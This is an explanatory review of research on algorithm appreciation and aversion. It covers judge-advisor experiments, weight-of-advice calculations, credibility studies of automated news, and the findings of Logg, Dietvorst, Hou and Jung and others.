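# Algorithm appreciation: when people follow algorithmic advice over human advice, and when they trust AI-written articles

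## How deference to advice and trust in articles are measured

Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to prefer advice, or give it more weight, because one believes it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) introduced the term in *Algorithm appreciation*, after a series of experiments in which people revised numerical guesses. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm's. Psychologists mostly study both by asking people to guess a number, such as a stranger's weight or a song's place in the charts, then showing them another figure and seeing how far they move towards it. Communication researchers study a related question about news, whether readers find an article by software or an AI model as credible as one by a journalist.

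Studies of advice and studies of news articles measure different acts. In an advice study, a person can use the advice to revise their own judgment, and the researcher records what they did with it. The question usually has a right answer, and participants are often paid for getting close to it. In a news experiment, readers rate a text they did not write, typically on a five- or seven-point scale, without first forming an estimate of their own. A result about one is therefore at best weak evidence about the other, because someone could rate an automated report on a company's earnings as perfectly accurate and still ignore the same software's forecast of next year's earnings.

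### Appreciation and aversion

"Algorithm aversion" is an older term than "algorithm appreciation". Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) to describe how forecasters often choose a person over a statistical model, even though the model is more accurate. Their experiments studied one cause, which is that people lose confidence in a model after seeing it err. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they used the term more narrowly, for people's failure to use algorithms after learning that the algorithms are imperfect. Both senses have been in use since. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which it did not set out to show.

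Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2024), in *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, concluded that the field has no shared understanding of what "aversion" and "appreciation" mean or how to measure them. They proposed defining aversion as a preference for humans over algorithms in decision-making. Their earlier paper, *Why are we averse towards algorithms?* (2020), had described it as a biased assessment. A patient who prefers a good doctor to a bad diagnostic program would be averse under the 2024 definition but not under the 2020 one.

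"Algorithm appreciation" now also has a looser meaning. In *Decoding algorithm appreciation*, Mahmud, Islam and colleagues define it as reliance, or a tendency to rely, on algorithms, with no comparison to a human advisor, so following a satnav would count.

To interpret a study, readers therefore need to know what was compared as well as how the result is labeled. Jussupow and colleagues sort decision settings by whether people are evaluating algorithms, human advisors, their own judgment or some combination of these. Logg and colleagues explain why comparing an algorithm with a person's own judgment can mislead. People discount nearly all advice, whoever gives it, so someone who prefers their own guess to an algorithm's may distrust algorithms or may just be overconfident. To tell which, a researcher needs a second group that gets advice from a human.

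### The judge-advisor system

The commonest procedure for such comparisons is the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley described in 1995. The participant, whom researchers call the judge, makes an estimate, then sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final answer, which may or may not differ from the first. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025) lists the usual material: the calories in a food, the date of a historical event, the distance between two cities. Numbers are convenient because the researcher can express the response to advice as a fraction, the weight on advice (WOA):

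WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds. She is then advised that he weighs 163 pounds, the figure Logg and colleagues gave people in their weight-guessing experiment. If she changes her estimate to 152, she has moved 9 of the 20 pounds between her guess and the advice, so her weight on advice (WOA) is 9/20, or 0.45. If she changes it to 149, her WOA is 6/20, or 0.30. WOA is 0 if she keeps her original guess and 1 if she adopts the advice.

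WOA is undefined if her first guess is 163, the same as the advice, because the denominator is then zero. If she lowers her estimate to 140 after seeing the advice, WOA is −0.15, and if she raises it to 165, WOA is 1.1. Logg and colleagues, following common practice, reset values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This keeps a few extreme answers from dominating the average, but it also counts people who move away from the advice as if they had ignored it.

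How far should she have moved? Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, work out the answer for a simple case, in which judge and advisor make independent errors and neither leans systematically too high or too low. The best weight on the advice is then

judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)

where the error variance is the average squared miss. For two equally good estimators the fraction is 0.5, and splitting the difference halves the error variance. If the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's, the fraction rises to 0.75. Even then the judge's own guess keeps a quarter of the weight, because it contains information that the advisor did not have.

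Averaging two estimates improves accuracy when they fall on opposite sides of the truth, because their errors partly cancel. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call this "bracketing". If a man weighs 160 pounds and the two guesses are 150 and 174, the guesses miss by 10 and 14 pounds, but their average misses by only 2. When both guesses fall on the same side, the average misses by exactly the mean of their two errors, so averaging does no harm. Many people in Larrick and Soll's experiments wrongly thought that the average of two estimates would be no more accurate than the average estimator.

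A WOA of 0.5 is the benchmark for advice from one advisor about as good as oneself, but people usually move only 30 to 35% of the way toward the advice, according to the research that Logg and colleagues summarize. The benchmark is higher for advice that pools many people's guesses, as the advice in most of their experiments did. By Bednarik and Schultze's formula, the average of ten equally good and independent guessers should get a weight of 10/11, or about 0.91. Real guessers share some of their errors, which lowers the figure, but a WOA of 0.45 for such advice is probably still far too low, so a group can show algorithm appreciation while underusing the algorithm.

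It is also hard to tell from an average WOA what individuals did. A group mean of 0.30 might come from ten people who each move 30% of the way toward the advice, or from three who adopt it and seven who ignore it. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, show that individual values cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. They therefore model the response as a quick decision to decline, adopt or compromise, followed, for those who compromise, by a more effortful judgment of how far to move. When they reanalyzed the data of Logg and colleagues with this model, they found that algorithm appreciation arose in the quick decision, because people were more likely to adopt advice outright when it came from an algorithm. Larger moves by those who compromised did not account for the effect.

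In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the same kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. People most often compromised and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full. The mix varied a great deal between studies, and in some of them people declined advice more often than they compromised.

Some experiments measure a choice between forecasters instead of WOA. Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose whether a model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. This shows which forecaster people prefer when they must pick one. It also suits cases where the human forecaster is the participant, since people can't take advice from themselves. WOA registers smaller differences, and it identifies people who would endorse an advisor if asked but don't change their own estimate after receiving the advice.

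### What the algorithm is

Dietvorst and colleagues use "algorithm" for any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting. Their participants saw statistical models built from real data, such as one that predicted how well applicants would do in a business school. In most of the experiments by Logg and colleagues, the algorithm was just an average of other people's estimates. The researchers could therefore give everyone the same number and truthfully describe it to some as an algorithm's output and to others as the estimate of earlier participants. Because the advice was identical, any difference in WOA between the groups must come from the description.

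A description of an adviser can suggest several things at once. Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define an algorithm. 42% mentioned mathematics, equations or calculation and 26% a step-by-step procedure, so most had a reasonable idea of the word, but their definitions don't measure how accurate they assumed the algorithm to be. The human advisers also varied, from "another participant" in one experiment to 48 or 275 people in others. Someone who prefers an algorithm to one anonymous stranger may simply have a low opinion of the stranger's advice.

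In news research, the algorithm writes the news text, a practice called automated journalism. Graefe and Bohlken (2020), in *Automated Journalism*, trace the idea to 1970, when Glahn described a method for "computer-produced worded weather forecasts." People wrote stock statements in advance, each for a particular output of a forecasting model, such as a combination of wind speed, precipitation and temperature. Template software for newsrooms works in much the same way, using rules to select prewritten sentences that fit the data.

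News organizations automated financial stories next. Thomson Financial had been automating company earnings stories for nearly a decade when the Associated Press drew wide attention in 2014 by deciding to automate its own. Weather and finance suited early automation because both supply plenty of accurate, machine-readable data. Since about 2022, newsrooms have also used large language models, which compose text from patterns learned from vast amounts of writing and don't need templates or tables of figures.

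The 12 studies that Graefe and Bohlken pooled, published between 2017 and 2020, date from the era of template-written articles. A football template can't add a goal that isn't in its data, whereas a language model can write about nearly anything and can make things up. Readers' trust in a template's match report therefore doesn't show that they would trust a chatbot's account of a war.

### Bylines and texts

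A researcher who has two reports of the same football match, one by a journalist and one by software, could run any of the three types of experiment that Graefe and Bohlken distinguish.

A researcher could show everybody the same report and tell a randomly chosen half of the readers that a journalist wrote it and the other half that software did. Only the byline differs, so it accounts for any systematic difference in the ratings. This is the closest equivalent for news to relabeled advice, in which the same advice is attributed to either a person or an algorithm.

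She could instead remove the bylines and give half the readers the journalist's report and half the software's. Any difference in how the two groups respond then comes from the text. Like the experiment with switched bylines, this one isolates a cause, but only for the texts she picked. Comparing a lively match report with a clumsy templated one shows only that those two texts differ. She would need several pairs, on several topics, before she could learn much about journalists and software in general.

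A researcher can also show each article under its true byline, as an honest newspaper would. The byline and the text then change together, so she cannot tell which one affected the ratings. Graefe and Bohlken call such results descriptive evidence and use "experimental" only for designs that vary the byline or the text alone.

A larger study can vary both the real author and the declared author of a text. In Germany in 2018, Graefe, Haim, Haarmann and Brosius gave 986 people texts on soccer or stocks in every combination of the two, so some people read software's work credited to a journalist and others read a journalist's work credited to software. This design lets researchers estimate the effects of the byline and the text separately from one sample, but it requires misleading some participants about who wrote their text.

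### Credibility scores and effect sizes

Ratings of trust in an article can measure either source credibility, which is how trustworthy and expert readers judge the author or outlet to be, or message credibility, which is how accurate and believable they judge the text itself to be. A reader may think little of a newspaper but still believe one of its reports. In *Measuring message credibility*, Appelman and Sundar (2016) built a scale for the text alone, on which readers rate how well the words "accurate," "authentic" and "believable" describe the content.

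*Believing in Credibility Measures* (Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 259 credibility measures from research published between 1951 and 2018. Most studies defined source and message separately, but their scales did not keep the two apart. The source of an online article is also unclear, because readers may have in mind the writer, the outlet or the website's operator. If the story is automated, they may also think of the software.

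This is a problem for Graefe and Bohlken's analysis of studies that used true bylines, where they rely on the separate source and message scales to distinguish the effect of the byline from the effect of the text. If the scales overlap, a reader's opinion of the byline can affect the score for the text. Hanimann and colleagues also distinguish credibility, a judgment of the case at hand, from trust, which they regard as an attitude based on earlier experience. An experiment with one short article therefore measures credibility and provides little evidence about trust.

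Some studies use five-point scales and others use seven or ten points, so comparing their results requires a common unit, such as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread within the groups. If readers give the journalist's report 3.6 out of 5 on average and the software's 3.3, and the standard deviation is 1 point, then d = 0.3. With bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen reader of the journalist's report would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the software's report about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The calculation is the same for advice, so two groups with average WOAs of 0.45 and 0.30, and a standard deviation of 0.36, differ by a d of about 0.42.

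Graefe and Bohlken call a d very small below 0.2, small from 0.2 to 0.5, medium from 0.5 to 0.8, large from 0.8 to 1.2, very large from 1.2 to 2.0, and huge from 2.0 up. The sign depends only on which average researchers subtract from the other, and the two fields tend to subtract in opposite directions. A positive d means that readers rated the human-written article higher in Graefe and Bohlken's analysis, but that people gave more weight to the algorithm in the experiments of Logg and colleagues.

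## The case that people give algorithmic advice more weight

Researchers had evidence that people defer to computers two decades before the term "algorithm appreciation" existed. The evidence came from studying expert systems, programs that use a specialist's knowledge, often written as if-then rules, to recommend what to do in a particular case. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) asked 84 people about such advice. When expert systems and human advisers gave the same supporting arguments, participants thought the expert systems were more objective and rational. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice was written as if-then rules and was said to come from an expert system.

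*User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999) looked at what people do when an expert system is wrong. In the experiment, 36 people agreed with the incorrect advice every time, and 35 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, did worse on questions about what they had read, and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had trusted the system and hardly studied its advice.

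Logg and colleagues cite the two papers as early signs that people side with a machine over a person, even after seeing it err, but the papers are weaker evidence than that. People can think an adviser is objective without following its advice, and the 1999 paper compares compliant users with skeptical ones. We would need to know how many people accept the same mistakes from a human to tell whether the 36 agreed because the adviser was a computer.

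### The same number from two sources

Logg and colleagues compared how people used advice from an algorithm with how they used advice from humans. In Experiment 1A, 202 people looked at a photograph of a man, guessed his weight, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and guessed again. An accurate final answer entered them in a raffle for $10. One group read that 163 was the average estimate of participants in a past experiment. The other read that it was the output of an algorithm that had run calculations on past participants' estimates. The number was the mean guess of 415 people, one pound below the man's actual weight of 164.

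People who were told the advice came from an algorithm had an average weight of advice (WOA) of 0.45, against 0.30 for those told it came from other participants (d = 0.42). Their confidence also rose more. Before the advice, both groups put the chance that their estimates were within 10 pounds of the truth at about 71%. Afterwards, the algorithm group put it at 80% and the other group at 75%.

Age made no difference to how much weight people gave the algorithm, though half of the sample was 28 or younger. How hard people found the task and how confident they had been in their first guess made no difference either. People who scored higher on an 11-question numeracy test gave the algorithm somewhat more weight (r = 0.21), but numeracy was not linked to the weight they gave human advice. The correlation for the algorithm is only suggestive, because it comes from about 100 people and is one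 of several that the researchers checked.

Experiment 1B used forecasts instead of estimates. Its 215 participants, aged 18 to 40, predicted where ten songs would place that week on the Hot 100, *Billboard* magazine's singles chart. For each song, they saw a graph of its earlier positions, made a forecast, saw the advice and forecast again. Each exactly correct forecast improved their chances in a raffle. The advice was always the mean forecast of 275 earlier participants, but some people read that it aggregated 275 people's predictions, while others read only that "an algorithm estimated" it. Average WOA was 0.21 for advice attributed to people and 0.37 for advice attributed to an algorithm. At those rates, someone who first put a song at 50 and then saw a forecast of 30 would revise to about 46 if the advice was attributed to people and about 43 if it was attributed to an algorithm.

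Logg and colleagues chose matchmaking for Experiment 1C because it was the most subjective task they could think of. Their 286 participants read a description of a woman called Julia or a man called Mike, then saw a photograph of a possible date. On scales from 1 to 100, they predicted how attractive and how funny Julia or Mike would find this person, and how much Julia or Mike would enjoy having dinner with them. The advice was an average of 48 earlier participants' answers, which for Julia's date was 54 for looks, 59 for humor and 58 for the dinner. Participants gave this advice more weight when told it came from an algorithm (WOA = 0.38) than when told it came from "48 people" (WOA = 0.26; d = 0.44). Julia and Mike were invented, with descriptions that differed only in their pronouns, so the experiment can't show whether following the advice made the predictions more accurate.

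The raw gap in WOA was similar across the three tasks: 0.15 for the weight task, 0.16 for songs and 0.12 for attraction. People therefore moved roughly another eighth to a sixth of the way toward the advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. These raw gaps are a better guide than the standardized effects, which make the difference look far larger for songs (d of about 0.76, based on the paper's t-test). Each person's score for songs averages ten forecasts, which removes much of the noise and so narrows the spread between people.

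Researchers who study judgment expected people to give human advice more weight than algorithmic advice. For Experiment 1D, Logg and colleagues recruited 119 of these researchers through personal requests and the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. (A table in the paper gives 199, apparently a misprint, since the statistical tests are for 119.) The researchers saw the matchmaking materials, read how WOA works and how people usually respond to advice, and predicted the results. More accurate predictions gave them a better chance at a $100 bonus. On average, they predicted that participants would give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants had given it 0.12 less. Graduate students, about a third of the group, were wrong by nearly the same margin as the more senior researchers.

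This is good evidence that the specialists who answered the email believed in algorithm aversion. However, they saw both descriptions, while each participant saw only one, and anyone who reads the two together is bound to wonder what difference the wording is supposed to make.

In Experiment 2, Logg and colleagues tested whether seeing both advisers would change participants' preference. Earlier studies that found aversion had often asked people to choose between a human and an algorithm, and people can judge an option quite differently when they can compare it with another. They repeated the weight-guessing task with 154 people from a university's subject pools and added a third group, who chose an adviser before seeing any advice. The human adviser this time was one other participant. In the groups without a choice, WOA was 0.50 for the algorithm and 0.35 for the participant (d = 0.44).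 Of the 52 people who could choose, 39 (75%) picked the algorithm. Their WOA was 0.52, compared with 0.41 among the 13 who picked the person, but 13 people are too few to draw a conclusion from that difference.

The preference for algorithmic advice weakened in a later experiment, when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people.

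### Theory of machine

The wording told participants almost nothing about the algorithm. For songs, the whole description was "An algorithm estimated", so the extra weight must have come from beliefs that people already held. Logg and colleagues call such beliefs a theory of machine, by analogy with theory of mind, the psychologists' term for how people work out what others believe and intend. A theory of machine is someone's idea of how an algorithm's judgment differs from a person's: what information goes in, how the algorithm processes it and what the output is worth.

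In Experiment 1B, the "algorithm" was the average of 275 strangers' forecasts of a song's rank. The description was truthful, but participants could have imagined something much more sophisticated. They might have wrongly assumed, for instance, that the algorithm used sales and streaming figures, weighed them the same way every time and therefore got closer to the right rank, none of which they would expect from a crowd of strangers.

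There is little evidence about what people imagine an algorithm to be. Most of it comes from definitions of "algorithm" that Logg and colleagues collected from participants in Experiment 2 and from MBA students. Most people gave mathematical or step-by-step definitions, while 14% described a formula or a piece of logic and 18% gave something else. One respondent wrote that an algorithm should return the same result for the same input "exactly and consistently," a belief that could make its advice seem safer than a person's.

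Logg and colleagues offer theory of machine as a framework for later research, but their own experiments barely test it. The numeracy result is consistent with the theory, since people who are comfortable with numbers might well expect more from calculation. So is Himmelstein and Budescu's later reanalysis, which traced the effect to a quick decision to adopt the advice outright. A person can make that decision based on the source alone, without thinking much about the number.

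It is also unclear whether people would give an algorithm more weight if they knew how it worked. Many algorithms have excellent records, so knowing more about them ought to increase people's trust. But Logg and colleagues suspect that explaining how a linear model minimizes its squared error might make someone uneasy with mathematics more doubtful. They defend their bare descriptions of algorithms by arguing that people meet algorithms this way in daily life; hardly anyone who checks a weather forecast, for example, knows what the model does.

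### Strangers, crowds and experts

Every human adviser in these experiments was a stranger, or a crowd of strangers, with no claimed expertise in weights, songs or romance. People may therefore have favored the algorithm mainly because they discounted advice from strangers.

Comparisons with crowds are especially hard to interpret. An average of 275 forecasts is usually much better than a single forecast, but Larrick and Soll found that many people don't realize this. Participants may have treated "275 other participants" as little better than one. The results are consistent with this, since people gave the crowd's estimate of the man's weight a WOA of 0.30 and a single participant's estimate 0.35, although the two figures come from different samples. If people undervalue averages, they may give an average more weight when it is called "an algorithm" partly because the label hides that it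 is an average. This can't fully explain the result of Experiment 1A, where both descriptions mentioned past participants' estimates.

Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, compared how earlier studies had described the advisers. The human adviser was usually a physician, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person" in studies where people preferred the human, and another participant or "other people" in studies where they preferred the algorithm. To test whether the descriptions could explain the conflicting results, Hou and Jung ran experiments that changed the descriptions and little else.

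The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and each received advice presented as coming from both humans and algorithms. Some questions were analytical, such as what percentage of a mixed color was purple. Others were creative, such as how many people out of 100 would find the second of two paintings more creative. The researchers made up the advice by using software to shift each participant's first answer up or down by 6 to 9 points, so that no adviser would seem closer to the participant's view than another.

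In Hou and Jung's first experiment, the human adviser was another Mechanical Turk worker and the machine was an AI with a name like "Galaxy II Artificial Intelligence System." Participants read that each had scored higher than most people in an earlier experiment. Weight of advice (WOA), which Hou and Jung call the influence factor, was 0.57 for the AI and 0.45 for the worker. In the second experiment, the human adviser was a group of experts with years of experience, and the machine was an algorithm built by aggregating several workers' answers. The result reversed, and WOA was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.58 for the experts.

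Participants also rated each adviser's expertise on a scale from 3 to 21. The AI scored 15.4 against the worker's 12.4, and the experts scored 16.6 against the aggregating algorithm's 13.2. When Hou and Jung controlled for these ratings, whether the adviser was human or machine no longer had a significant effect. They concluded that people follow whichever adviser seems more competent. That is plausible, but participants gave their ratings after using the advice, so some may have rated an adviser highly because they had just followed it.

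A third experiment compared all four of these advisers and two more, "a person" and "a computer," each supposedly picked at random from an earlier experiment. Every participant got one human and one machine, and answered only analytical questions. The average results Hou and Jung report for each description were:

| Adviser | WOA | Rated expertise (3–21) |
|---|---|---|
| Group of experts with years of experience | 0.69 | 17.2 |
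| AI that scored higher than most participants | 0.61 | 16.5 |
| Computer picked at random | 0.56 | 15.4 |
| Algorithm that aggregates workers' answers | 0.51 | 15.5 |
| Person picked at random | 0.44 | 12.6 |
| Worker who scored higher than most participants | 0.41 | 14.0 |

A researcher would have reported algorithm appreciation after comparing only the AI with the worker, but aversion after comparing only the aggregating algorithm with the experts. Across all six descriptions, machines averaged 0.56 and humans 0.52, a difference that chance could easily produce. The human advisers also varied more than the machines, with a range of 0.28 compared with 0.10. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend more on which human the researcher picks than on which machine.

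The table also contains some support for algorithm appreciation. When the human and the machine had the same description, the machine's figure was higher both times, by 0.20 for the high scorers and 0.12 for the advisers picked at random, although the second gap was not statistically significant.

Hou and Jung excluded most of their participants, which is a serious weakness in these experiments. They kept 47 of 120 in the first experiment, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the third. They had registered the exclusion rules in advance, and many of the people they excluded had failed an attention check. But one rule excluded anyone who, on any question, moved away from the advice by more than half the distance to it, or overshot it by more than half that distance. This rule selects participants by the behavior that the experiments measure. In the third experiment, no difference between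 a human and a machine remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons; only the differences between the experts and the two other humans did.

Logg and colleagues anticipated the objection about strangers in 2019. Their main defense is that giving people identical advice and changing only its label isolates the label's effect, whereas a study that compares a doctor with a program may be measuring beliefs about the quality of that doctor. There is also no agreed standard for how much weight a single expert deserves, so it is hard to say whether people who side with the expert are making a mistake. They considered it fair to compare the algorithm with people much like the participants, and doing so let them avoid lying about where the advice came from.

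This defense supports the claim that the word "algorithm" led people to give advice more weight. It gives weaker support to the paper's subtitle, "People prefer algorithmic to human judgment," because human judgment includes that of experts, such as cardiologists, as well as that of strangers on the internet. Logg and colleagues accept that people may prefer human experts to people like themselves, and that this preference may be stronger than any appreciation of algorithms.

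Hou and Jung go further and doubt that a neutral comparison exists, because the same description can mean different things when applied to a person and a machine. For instance, "a group of experts" sounds more impressive than one expert, but a group of algorithms doesn't sound much better than one algorithm. If they are right, we can't say whether people prefer algorithms or humans by default without specifying which algorithm and which human.

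*Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) compared an algorithm with a human expert on terms about as even as possible. In the study, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income in the stock market and chose between the two to handle it. Each option had an estimated return of 3% or 21%, and either left the final decision to the participant or took it away. The researchers varied these features independently for the two advisers, so neither had an advantage overall. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average answer was 3.75, slightly toward the expert but not significantly different from the midpoint (d = −0.11). This is weaker evidence than a WOA experiment because the investment was hypothetical and participants didn't revise an estimate. But it suggests that the 75% who chose the algorithm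 in Experiment 2 did so partly because the alternative was another participant's guess.

### Algorithms with a track record, and algorithms with human help

Participants in Experiments 1A to 2 never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues reply that people often have to use advice without knowing how good it is. It may take years to find out whether a geopolitical forecast was right, and an employer never learns how the rejected candidates would have done. The reply is fair for such cases, but it doesn't show whether people still give algorithmic advice more weight after seeing the algorithm make mistakes.

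*Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, by Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, reports that people discounted advice less when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a human, even after feedback showed them that the algorithm was good but imperfect. The two preregistered studies changed only the label on identical advice. The researchers had expected the feedback to produce aversion, which they wanted to overcome with hybrid advice that combined human and algorithmic judgment. Hybrid advice got no more weight than purely algorithmic advice, however they defined "hybrid." The finding addresses the objection that participants in earlier studies had not seen the algorithm err, and it counts for more because the researchers expected the opposite. However, their conference abstract gives no sample or effect sizes, so it is evidence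 for the direction of the effect but not its size.

In *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) also found that human involvement adds little to the weight people give advice. They compared advice from algorithms, human experts and "human-in-the-loop" systems, in which a person works with or oversees an algorithm. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. When told how accurate each source was, participants relied more on the more accurate sources, whatever their type. This fits Hou and Jung's view that people respond to apparent competence, although if expectations alone determined the weight, the combined systems should have received the most.

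One possible reason higher expectations do not lead to more use is that people answer a question about accuracy by reasoning that two kinds of judgment must be better than one, but revise their estimates out of habit. Neither study settles this. Companies that advertise "human oversight" of their software may make it sound better without making anyone more likely to follow its advice.

Repeated experience with advisers can change people's initial preference for algorithmic or human advice. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* describes five preregistered studies with 1,351 participants, most of whom chose repeatedly between lotteries whose odds they didn't know. They could get advice from algorithms and from people who had experience with the task. The human advisers tended to recommend whichever option was better most of the time, even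 when it was worse on average. For example, a gamble might earn an extra dollar nine times out of ten but lose twenty dollars the tenth time. Some of the algorithms did the same, while others maximized the average payoff. Participants learned to prefer whichever adviser favored the option that usually won, human or algorithm, and this often overturned their initial preference. So an initial preference for algorithms may not last where feedback is quick, and the preference that replaces it may not be for better advice.

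### Experiments that find no difference

Several other recent studies find neither appreciation nor aversion. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, ran a preregistered online experiment in which people evaluated answers to economic questions, some objective and some subjective, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had produced them. They did not systematically favor the human answers, which counts against a general aversion to algorithms but does not show a preference for them.

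A more direct challenge comes from Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), who gave laypeople the same advice and varied only whether it was labeled as human or AI, essentially the design of the 2019 experiments. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) plots how far those participants revised their beliefs in response to advice of different strengths, and the patterns are similar for both labels. So the label effect doesn't always appear when researchers hold the advice constant.

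*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) summarizes earlier research in which some experiments found aversion to algorithmic advice, some found appreciation and several found neither. According to that summary, the more recent evidence suggests that people use advice from algorithms and chatbots about as much as advice from humans.

*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports an experiment in which participants agreed with algorithmic and human advice equally often but took longer to accept the algorithm's. A model fitted to their choices and response times indicated that they needed more evidence before accepting or rejecting algorithmic advice. The researchers interpret the delay as a form of algorithm aversion. A WOA score would not show this delay, because it measures only how much the advice changes people's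 answers.

The results may be mixed partly because the comparison has changed since 2019. Earlier participants who were told only that advice came from "an algorithm" could imagine any kind they liked, whereas many participants in recent studies have probably used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference, and Darrah and colleagues' result, with an openly imperfect algorithm, counts somewhat against it.

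Chatbots also hold conversations, whereas the adviser in nearly all of this research supplies a number, a yes-or-no cue or a fixed piece of text. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that an open-ended conversation gives people more evidence of an adviser's competence, but also gives the adviser more ways to persuade them, such as rhetoric, emotional language and appeals to authority. The person guessing a stranger's weight saw only "163 pounds", while a chatbot would also have explained the estimate.

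## The case that people resist algorithmic advice

The judgment researchers who wrongly expected algorithm aversion in the matchmaking experiment worked in a field that had compared people's forecasts with those of formulas for decades. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 such studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. Robyn Dawes later gathered evidence that even simple linear models, which multiply each piece of information by a fixed weight and add up the results, beat experts at clinical diagnosis and at predicting how well graduate students would do. In 2000 Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behavior. According to Dietvorst and colleagues, the formulas in those studies outperformed people by about 10% on average and beat them far more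 often than they lost.

Dawes's formulas were crude. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *When People Don't Trust Algorithms*, Dietvorst describes one for student admissions that used four or five variables, such as grades and test scores, and says many of these formulas weren't properly calibrated. A crude formula can still outperform an admissions officer because it gives the same application the same score every time, while the officer may judge it differently at different times of day. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) write that algorithms often do better partly because they are consistent, lack some cognitive biases, and avoid slips such as miscalculation.

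Logg and colleagues trace the first scholarly mention of distrust in algorithms to Meehl's own book, which describes how skeptically experts received the findings. Daniel Kahneman later wrote that clinical psychologists had reacted with "hostility and disbelief." These accounts were anecdotal, and decades passed before anyone tested them, but later surveys give them some support. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms for clinical predictions, and a 2007 survey of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom ignored algorithms or gave them too little weight. The reasons are less clear, since a psychologist who doesn't use formulas might distrust them or might not have a suitable one.

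Researchers also found resistance among people with no professional pride at stake. In *Do patients trust computers?*, Promberger and Baron (2006) asked people whether they would have an operation in various medical scenarios. Participants were more likely to follow a recommendation from a physician than one from a computer program. They said they would feel less responsible if they followed a recommendation than if they went against it, and a physician's recommendation relieved them of more responsibility than a program's. That difference explained part of their preference for the physician. In a second study, participants were keener to make the decision themselves when the recommendation came from a program, and they trusted the physician more to make a good decision.

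If responsibility is part of the reason, making the program more accurate may not be enough to persuade patients. Someone who has a bad operation on a doctor's advice can tell herself she did what any sensible person would have. But the alternative to the program was again a trained expert, so the answers may partly reflect respect for doctors. Preferring the doctor is a mistake only if the program is more accurate. NYU Stern's *Professor Andrea Bonezzi's joint research on consumers' receptivity to medical AI* (2019) describes later experiments that found similar reluctance for services from skin cancer screening to pacemaker surgery. Patients were less likely to use care provided by AI and wanted to pay less for it.

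### Seeing the algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people would abandon a model after seeing it err. To remove doubt about who was more accurate, they used real data and a model that reliably beat their participants.

In Study 1, researchers asked 361 people in a university lab to act as MBA admissions officers. The participants read real applicants' files, which included test scores, work experience, and ratings of essays and interviews, and predicted each student's percentile rank in the class. The rank combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the student's employer after graduation, and job success two years later. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kind of data.

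Before the paid part of the study, one group made 15 forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another group saw the model's 15 forecasts and the right answers, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. The choice applied to all ten applicants, so nobody could use the model for only some of them.

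Studies 3a and 3b used an easier task, which was to rank a US state from 1 to 50 by how many airline passengers had departed from it in 2011. Participants knew facts such as the state's population rank and number of major airports. In Study 3b, the larger of the two with 1,036 participants, people's paid forecasts missed by 8.3 ranks on average and the model's by 4.3. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data from Study 3b, gives the number who bet on the model in each group:

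| What participants saw before choosing | Participants | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Overall, 57% of participants who hadn't seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce how often people chose their own forecasts.

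People turned away from the model even when they had seen it forecast better than the human. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and the model was more accurate for 83% of them. These people were still less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was statistically significant in all but Study 3a of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

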